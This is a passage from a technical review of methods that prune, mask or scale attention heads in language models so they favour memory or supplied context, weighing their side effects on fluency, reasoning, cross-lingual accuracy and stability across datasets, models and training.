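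To choose the heads, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro gave each one an on/off switch. They froze the model's weights and trained the switches to minimize this quantity:

max(0, loss with switches − original loss) + 0.0001 × sum of switch values

The loss is the average of −ln p on text from a benchmark. The first term penalizes any increase in the loss, and the second penalizes heads that stay on, so training tends to switch off heads that aren't needed to predict the benchmark text. One search used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another used LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. The table shows the results for WikiText, with memorization measured at 32 tokens.

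| Model | Heads zeroed | Perplexity, all heads | Perplexity, chosen heads zeroed | Perplexity, random heads zeroed | Memorized passages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 → 473 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 → 2,875 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 → 3,500 |

Across the three models, both benchmarks and all three lengths, the number of memorized passages fell by 44% to 94%. Perplexity on WikiText improved slightly. The models pruned for LAMBADA stayed within about half a point of their original accuracy on it.

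These results show that a model can lose many heads without harm on one kind of text, but not that it keeps its other abilities. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested each pruned model only on new text from the benchmark used to choose which heads to prune, and the search was designed to keep the loss on that benchmark low. They report no LAMBADA score for the models pruned on WikiText, and no WikiText score for those pruned on LAMBADA.

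In their results, the choice of benchmark seems to matter. In GPT-2 XL, the WikiText search removed 729 heads and the LAMBADA search removed 558, so the LAMBADA search kept at least 171 heads that the WikiText search discarded. The corresponding minimum is 147 heads in Pythia-2.8B and 130 in Pythia-6.9B. Some of these heads may be useful for LAMBADA, although a search that stopped early would leave the same gap. The improvement on WikiText also calls for caution, because it suggests that the switches partly adapted the models to Wikipedia's style.

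Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that the two benchmarks may not reflect factual recall or reasoning over long texts, both of which a model needs to answer from documents. Pruning may also make copying harder. In the pruned Pythia-2.8B, the remaining heads were 22.5% less likely to put over 95% of their attention on a single token, even in passages that the model had not memorized. Copying an answer from a document probably depends on such sharp attention, but the study didn't test this.

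The random control shows why a drop in the unwanted behaviour isn't enough. After random pruning, GPT-2 XL reproduced only 330 of the memorized passages, fewer than the 473 left after careful pruning, because it could hardly predict text at all. A drop in memory answers can mislead in the same way, as it did in OPT-1.3B after PH3. (The three random-pruning counts for GPT-2 XL are identical for the two benchmarks, although the number of pruned heads differs, so one set is probably a copying error.)

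Perplexity on a fixed text also misses problems that appear only when the edited model generates its own text. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), which adds vectors to a model's activations, measures the perplexity of the steered replies with the steering switched off. With it on, perplexity would be artificially low because the same steering had made those replies more likely. Over 50 questions, mean perplexity rose from 2.27 without steering to 2.48 and 2.60 under two versions of the method, while a fluency rating fell from 4.16 to about 4.0. The rating also helps because a reply that repeats the prompt can be bad despite having low perplexity.

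### Reasoning and following instructions

Direct tests of general abilities are less reassuring. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) masked 25 heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The heads were either random, the strongest retrieval heads, or the strongest "retrieval-transition heads", which attend to a word in one language while the model writes its translation in another. They tested the models on MMLU-ProX, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in many languages, and on XQuAD, where the answer is in a passage. Scores are averaged over five languages for MMLU-ProX and three for XQuAD.

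| Heads masked | Qwen2.5, MMLU-ProX accuracy | Llama 3.1, MMLU-ProX accuracy | Qwen2.5, XQuAD F1 | Llama 3.1, XQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 29.3 | 10.3 | 31.7 |
| 25 random | 36.1 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 33.3 |
| 25 retrieval | 28.8 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 26.4 |
| 25 retrieval-transition | 17.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 24.7 |

In Llama, masking 2.4% of the heads cut accuracy on the reasoning questions by more than half, a larger loss than on the passages the heads are supposed to help with. The prompts asked the models to reason in writing, so the models probably use these heads to look back at the question and their own earlier steps. Simple arithmetic, which survived the removal of LOCOS heads, requires much less looking back.

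The damage also depends on the language. Masking the retrieval-transition heads lowered Qwen2.5's score from 42.6% to 30.6% in English but from 40.6% to 7.1% in German, so testing only in English would miss most of the loss.

Pruning toward memory targets heads that copy from the prompt. Someone who wants a model to follow documents would not remove retrieval heads on purpose, but in CUB even pruning toward context sometimes removed context heads.

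Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested JuICE on tasks that involve no simple conflict between two answers. On both tests of instruction-following, JuICE lowered the scores of all four models, by 1.3 to 2.6 points on IFEval and 0.7 to 1.5 on FollowBench. Across all seven tasks, which also include retrieved documents and long conversations, JuICE did worse than the unmodified models in 23 of 28 comparisons, equally well in two and better in three.

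Most of these losses are small, and the researchers who ran the test have a competing method. Lou and colleagues also cite the PH3 paper as the source of JuICE and the JuICE paper as the source of PH3, which raises some doubt about which method they ran under each name. Their unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.6% on IFEval, while Gema and colleagues measured 70.2% for the earlier Llama 3 8B, so the absolute scores aren't comparable. Still, the differences are consistently in the same direction, which suggests that JuICE has side effects.

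### How many conflicts make an edit worthwhile?

An edit that flips answers on conflicts can also flip answers that were already right. Suppose the Paris head and the MLPs each add 2.0 to "Paris". Pruning the head lowers "Paris" to 2.0, and scaling the head by α = −0.7 lowers it to 0.6. On a conflict where "Rome" has 1.5, only the scaling makes the model answer "Rome". Without a document, when the closest rival is "Lyon" with 1.0, the same scaling makes the model wrongly answer "Lyon", while pruning leaves "Paris" ahead.

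Li and colleagues measured both effects when steering toward memory and away from a false text. In Gemma, averaged over six kinds of fact, PH3 raised accuracy on substitution conflicts from 11.3% to 41.1%, a gain of 29.8 points. It lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 78.1% to 61.2%, a cost of 16.9 points. If an operator leaves the edit on for every prompt, and a share s of the prompts are conflicts, then:

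change in accuracy = s × 29.8 − (1 − s) × 16.9

The net change is zero when s = 16.9 / (16.9 + 29.8), or about 36%, so PH3 helps Gemma overall only if more than that share of prompts contain a false sentence of this kind.

The average hides large differences between kinds of fact. The table applies the same sum to each.

| Kind of fact | Clean prompts | Substitution conflicts | Conflicts needed to break even |
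|---|---|---|---|
| Official languages | 96.9 → 90.7 | 23.5 → 72.8 | 11% |
| Athletes' sports | 93.4 → 86.6 | 18.1 → 71.6 | 11% |
| Capitals | 94.1 → 84.3 | 15.1 → 64.3 | 17% |
| Company headquarters | 64.2 → 44.3 | 0.7 → 22.4 | 48% |
| Company founders | 47.0 → 28.1 | 2.7 → 10.8 | 70% |
| Book authors | 73.0 → 33.3 | 7.7 → 4.8 | Never |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using prompts about capitals, and the edit did the most harm on prompts about authors, founders and headquarters. For book authors, accuracy fell by 40 points on clean prompts and also fell slightly on conflict prompts.

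Gemma is the worst case of the three models in the paper's main table. In LLaMA2-7B, PH3 lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points on clean prompts and raised it by 56.1 points on prompts with conflicts, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 3% of prompts contain a conflict. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on clean prompts rose by 2 points. Gemma is much smaller than the two Llama models, so each of its heads may have more functions, but three models are too few to establish this.

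The sum weights all errors equally, and it may overstate the problem because software can easily detect whether a prompt contains a document and switch the edit off when it doesn't. The remaining losses are on prompts whose text is true or irrelevant, and clean prompts are only a rough substitute for those.

The sum can't be calculated for steering toward the document because Li and colleagues' table for that direction has no conflict-free column. The closest available measurement is from Lou and colleagues, who added a vector to the residual stream instead of editing heads. On questions that the model answered correctly without any supplied text, pushing toward the context with this vector lowered accuracy from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7% on four datasets.

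If the same settings produced the reported gains on conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B, the break-even share ranges from 28% on MemoTrap to 92% on CounterFact, where the vector gained only 0.7 points. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the test used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall.

### A minimal test

An operator could check most of these costs with five steps, using the same facts throughout so that the results are comparable.

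1. **Hold out a set of conflicts.** The test prompts should differ in wording and subject from those that selected the heads and the strength. Some should contain true updates, such as Kazakhstan's return to the name Astana, because an edit that works only on absurd claims is of little use. For each prompt, count context answers, memory answers and all other replies separately.

2. **Build matching prompts without a conflict.** For the France question, one version has no text, one states that the capital is Paris, and one contains an unrelated sentence about Peru. Run the original and edited models on the same prompts, and count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. With 1,000 prompts and accuracy near 80%, chance alone can move a single score by about 2.5 points in either direction, so a comparison of two averages could miss a loss as small as PH3's in LLaMA2-7B.

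3. **Measure fluency.** Compute perplexity on ordinary text that played no part in choosing the heads, and let the original model score some longer replies from the edited one. A small benchmark of reasoning or instruction-following, in every language that the users write in, would catch losses like those in Patel and colleagues' study.

4. **Prune random heads as a control.** Take the same number of heads from the same layers, and repeat with at least five random draws. One draw can mislead. When Gema and colleagues masked more and more random heads in Llama 3 8B, the factual consistency of its summaries fell almost as steadily as when they masked retrieval heads, but the results varied widely. If random pruning raises the context usage rate as much as the chosen heads do, the gain probably comes from general damage.

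5. **Try several strengths.** For a single memory head, these could be α = 0.5, 0 and −0.7, and for a group, several numbers of heads as well. In their study of models that read images, Ortu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 20 edited heads, and that captions drifted further from the original as the strength increased. Plot the gain on conflicts against the loss on the matching prompts at each strength, and use the expected share of conflicts to choose between them. If only one prompt in ten is a conflict, each point lost on the other nine cancels nine points gained on the conflicts.

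## Do the heads and the gains carry over to other datasets and models?

An operator could skip much of this testing if results carried over from the published experiments. Researchers often write that their heads "generalize", but the word can stand for five different claims:

- The same heads work on a new relation, such as official languages instead of capitals.
- The same heads work on a new text format, such as a passage instead of a sentence.
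- The same heads work on a new task, such as answering search queries.
- The search finds useful heads again when researchers repeat it on a new model.
- The same head positions matter in a related model, such as a chat model and the base model it comes from.

The table sorts the earlier results by claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New relation | Jin and colleagues: heads from capitals helped on languages, countries and continents. Li and colleagues: JuICE heads from capitals worked on six kinds of fact | Yu and colleagues: head 15.7 failed on CounterFact. Dotsinski and colleagues: the edit worked in only three subject categories |
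| New text format | Jin and colleagues: heads from single sentences helped on documents in most models | Li and colleagues: two of four heads reversed on paragraphs. Hagström and colleagues: no average gain on altered Wikipedia passages |
| New task | Zhang and colleagues: PASTA heads chosen without CounterFact still worked on it. Jin and colleagues: recall rose on search queries | Lou and colleagues: JuICE mostly lowered scores on seven other tasks |
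| Search repeated on a new model | Jin and colleagues: gains in eight models. Li and colleagues: gains in six | Dotsinski and colleagues: weak effect in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Same positions in a related model | Pandere and colleagues: base and tuned models shared most top heads. Choi and colleagues: similar probe scores within families | Pandere and colleagues: removing the heads mattered less in tuned models |

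Gains carry over best when the subject changes but the wording stays the same, and they shrink as the text becomes more like a real document. In several of the failures, however, more than one thing changed at once, as in Yu and colleagues' test of head 15.7 on CounterFact.

Repeating the search on each new model has the best record, but it helps an operator least because it saves no work. The number of heads to edit may also have to grow with the model. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) partly disabled retrieval heads by zeroing an eighth of the numbers that each head uses to decide where to attend, then tested recall of a random passphrase hidden in a long text. In Qwen2.5-14B, which had 101 detected heads, recall fell by about 5 points when the edit covered 30% of them, 59 points at half and 98 points at all. An edit to a fixed number of heads can therefore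 look useless in a larger model only because it covers too few. This may partly explain why changing one or two heads did little in Llama 3.1 8B.

The grouping of heads in Qwen2.5 may have distorted the CUB search. In the 7B model, Bayram found that groups of seven heads with at least one retrieval head contained 2.1 retrieval heads on average, and that only 3.7% of these groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads. If memory heads are scattered in the same way, and if the CUB search treated each group as one head, pruning a group would have removed about two memory heads and five unrelated ones.

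### Measuring the stability of a head list

Suppose a researcher ranks the heads of one model on two datasets and keeps the top 50 each time. The simplest measure of agreement is the overlap, the number of heads on both lists. Some overlap occurs by chance. For lists of n and m heads in a model with N heads:

heads shared by chance = n × m / N

In a model of 1,024 heads, two random lists of 50 share 50 × 50 / 1,024 heads on average, or about 2.4, and would share ten or more in fewer than 1 in 5,000 draws. Two datasets whose lists shared ten heads would therefore overlap far more than chance predicts, but each list would still contain 40 heads that the other lacks. An operator who pruned the 50 heads from one dataset while serving prompts like those in the other would mostly prune heads that the second search didn't choose. The damage could be small if the ten shared heads had most of the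 effect, but counting shared heads doesn't measure their effect.

The Jaccard index divides the overlap by the number of different heads on the two lists together:

Jaccard index = shared heads / (n + m − shared heads)

| Shared heads, two lists of 50 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 2.4 (chance) | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 0.82 |

The index runs from 0 to 1, but it can reach 1 only if the lists are equally long. If all 13 heads on one list also appear on a list of 100, the index is 0.13.

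Rank correlation uses all the heads instead of a shortlist. Spearman's version compares each head's rank in the two rankings. If d is the difference between a head's two ranks, and no heads are tied:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N × (N² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it gives the order of hundreds of unimportant heads as much weight as the order of the top few. It also breaks down when many heads tie. In Qwen2.5-7B, 86% of the heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero, so Bayram set the rank correlation aside for that model.

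Any of these measures needs a baseline from two samples of the same data. If the 50 heads selected on each sample have 30 in common, an overlap of 25 across datasets is only slightly lower. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supplies such a baseline for a simple copying task. It ranks heads on single examples by the effect of ablating them, and compares the top 16 for each pair of examples. In most of the models, the overlap was much higher than between random lists. The comparison included only training runs in which the model could copy correctly on every example.

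The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of data. Bayram scored the heads of OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in two ways on the same kind of test. A quick score recorded how often a head's strongest attention just before the answer fell on the passphrase sentence. A stricter score measured attention from the answer's tokens to that sentence. The two resulting lists of heads had a Jaccard index of 0.47 in OLMo and only 0.22 in Qwen. If the Qwen lists held 59 heads each, the number selected by the quick score in the main comparison, they shared about 21 heads, against 4 expected by chance.

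Both lists can still be useful. Masking the 58 heads that the quick score found in one run on Qwen lowered recall from 100% to 58%, while masking 58 random heads did no harm. The quick score did badly on Mistral-7B, though. Partly disabling half of the heads it found lowered recall by about 20 points, but the same edit to other heads in the same layers lowered it further, to 58.5%. When the stricter score chose the heads, the edit brought recall to zero, and editing the comparison heads had no effect. These Mistral results each come from a single run, but they suggest that a poor score can make a model's heads look less specialized than they are.

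### Heads that change from token to token

A head's average score can be stable while its activity changes within a single reply. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) found that each head's retrieval score hardly varied between documents in two Qwen3 models, so one long text was enough to sort the heads. Lin and colleagues examined retrieval heads token by token in five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and found that the set of active heads changed constantly.

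Lin and colleagues hid a random identification code in a long text and asked the model for it. They counted a head as active for a token if it earned credit for that token under Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, which requires the head's highest attention weight to fall on that token. They compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list of the 20 heads that were active most often overall.

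| Model | Heads in total | Active per token | Active at least once | Jaccard index with the fixed 20 | Active heads on a fixed list of 20 | Active heads on a fixed list of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.35 | 66% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.31 | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.46 | 63% | 91% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.21 | 73% | 99% |
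| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 66% | 99% |

The last two columns are rough estimates from the published averages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed list of 100 heads includes nearly all of the 13 active heads, because its Jaccard index with them is 0.12 and the highest possible value for sets of those sizes is 0.13. Lin and colleagues conclude instead that even long lists leave most active heads uncovered, because the index falls from 0.35 to 0.12 as the list grows from 20 to 100 heads.

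A fixed list of heads is therefore inaccurate whether it is short or long. In Llama 3.1 8B, a list of 20 misses about a third of the heads that are copying at a typical moment, and about 11 of its heads are not copying then. A list of 100 misses few, but about 87 of its heads are not copying. Amplifying all 100 would also amplify whatever else those heads were doing.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap index between the sets of active heads at consecutive tokens was 0.28, or about 6 shared heads out of 13. Some of this turnover probably comes from the definition, which counts a head as inactive when its attention to the correct token drops from first to second place, even if the weight has barely changed.

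Lin and colleagues then masked heads in Llama 3.1 8B. For each token they ran the model once to see which heads were active, masked those heads and ran it again. The model almost always failed to reproduce the code, whereas masking the same average number of heads from the fixed ranking caused only some failures. When they masked the active heads in stages, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed 20 became active in their place. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

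This comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after seeing which token the model was about to write. They could also mask 25 heads at a step that used 25, while with the fixed list they masked the same number at every step. The result is good evidence that heads outside the top 20 matter at particular moments, but it doesn't show that an operator would gain by switching lists during a reply.

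A more practical test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages. The model saw only the parts of the text that five chosen heads attended to most. These heads were either fixed or chosen at each step by a probe that predicted the best five from the model's final hidden state. Compared with fixed heads, changing heads raised the F1 score from 51.0 to 55.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.5 to 1.8 points in three other models, but lowered it from 53.9 to 49.9 in Llama 3.2 3B. With ten heads instead of five, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8 with changing heads, 37.7 with fixed ones and 37.1 to 38.1 with random ones, so the choice of heads hardly mattered. Lin and colleagues used the heads only to select text and did not amplify any of them.

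### Do heads keep their roles through training?

If heads take on stable roles early in training, an operator could reuse a list of heads when a developer releases an updated version of a model. The evidence that roles stay stable is better for continued training than for initial training. *Time Course MechInterp* reports that heads take on broad roles first and specialize later. Heads that had specialized in a particular answer often became inactive again, while general heads were more stable. The heads that seem most useful for editing one kind of fact may therefore be among the least stable.

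Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from a single training run. The count stayed near 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. The finished model had only 87 in the main comparison. Later training may have removed most of them, or the two counts may have been made with different settings, so the timing of the jump is more credible than its size. The counts also can't show whether the same heads remained retrieval heads from one version to the next.

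Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, compared lists of the top retrieval heads. They continued training Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B on 200 billion tokens to double the length of text it could handle, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. At six points in the training, they listed the 30 heads with the highest retrieval scores out of the model's 1,024. Two random lists of 30 would share about one head.

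| Further training, in tokens | Top-30 heads shared | Jaccard index | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the original training largely fixes which heads retrieve, and that further training strengthens them. But the figures compare only neighbouring points, so if different heads dropped out each time, the first and last lists could share as few as 17 heads. The heads' scores also rose, so a scaling factor tuned on the earlier model might be too strong for the later one.

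*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found the same persistence in models with 0.6 billion parameters. Continued training raised the average number of retrieval heads from 4.0 to 7.0 in models with narrow heads and from 5.0 to 6.3 in models with wide ones, and every head detected before this training was detected again afterwards. Pandere and colleagues found that instruction tuning also leaves most of the important heads in place, although it weakens their effect.

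There is no reason to expect head positions to match between separately trained models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Heads can differ even between retrained copies of the same design. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares such copies of GPT-like models and finds that heads in the middle layers vary most and that deeper models vary more than shallow ones. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made the heads considerably more stable. The running sum varied much less than the heads, which is a point in favour of methods that add a vector to it.

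Choi and colleagues took two unrelated models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and rotated the probes trained on one to match those of the other. The correlation between the two models' head scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31, still far below the correlations within a model family. They fitted the rotation to the probes of both models, so some of the rise may come from the fitting itself.

The positions and number of these heads change with model size. Yu and colleagues found their memory head in layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B and in layer 17 of Pythia-2.8B. Bayram detected 59 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 101 in the 14B version. No study above maps the heads of a small model onto a larger one, so an operator who switches to a larger model has to search for the heads again.

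### The largest and newest models tested

Gema and colleagues applied DeCoRe to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024, which is the largest model used to test a method for making models follow their documents. PH3 was tested on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and JuICE's context tests went up to 8 billion. Gema, Alex and Minervini masked heads in newer models of up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1, but only to learn which heads matter, not to improve the answers. Larger or newer tests may exist, since new work appears every month.

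The newest models edited to improve faithfulness are mostly small ones from 2025. Choi and colleagues applied TruthProbe to Qwen3-8B and InternLM3-8B, with the doubtful gains on HaluEval described earlier, and reused its scores in two image-reading models. The tests of the image-reading models left little room for improvement, and the gains were small. On questions about whether a picture contains an object, accuracy went from 88.59% to 88.63% in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 90.49% to 90.58% in InternVL3-9B. In written descriptions, the share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 17.4% to 15.6% in InternVL3-9B but rose from 9.4% to 9.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

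None of these studies edits the heads of a model released in 2026. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Hunyuan-A13B, for example, has 80 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, which passes through one shared expert and 8 of 64 specialized ones. The attention heads work as usual, so the same edits are possible. But pruning a head changes the router's input, so the router may send the token to different experts. The answer could then change more abruptly than in an ordinary model, and gradient scores would be a poor guide to which heads to edit, because they assume small, smooth changes.

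The evidence on mixture-of-experts models covers only where the heads are. *Full Attention Strikes Back* found relatively few strong retrieval heads in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think, almost all in the second half of the network. Liang and colleagues leave interventions on Hunyuan's heads to future work.

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Think is also a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of working before it answers. Its retrieval heads had much the same distribution as those of the coding model, so a search would probably find them. We don't know how an edit would affect the reasoning. A model may copy the context answer into its working early and then take the final answer from there, so the heads that matter at the end may be attending to the model's own text. Long outputs also give an edit more chances to do harm. If it spoiled one token in a thousand, about 95% of 50-token replies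 would have no spoiled tokens, but fewer than 1% of 5,000-token replies would. A model can sometimes correct its own mistakes, which would reduce the harm.

Patel and colleagues found losses in their own reasoning tests, which fits a finding they cite from Wu and colleagues that masking 50 retrieval heads cut performance by up to half on tasks that require written reasoning. The closest test of a faithfulness method on such tasks is DeCoRe on MuSiQue, where the Llama 3 models wrote short reasoning before answering. DeCoRe helped the 8B model more than the 70B one.
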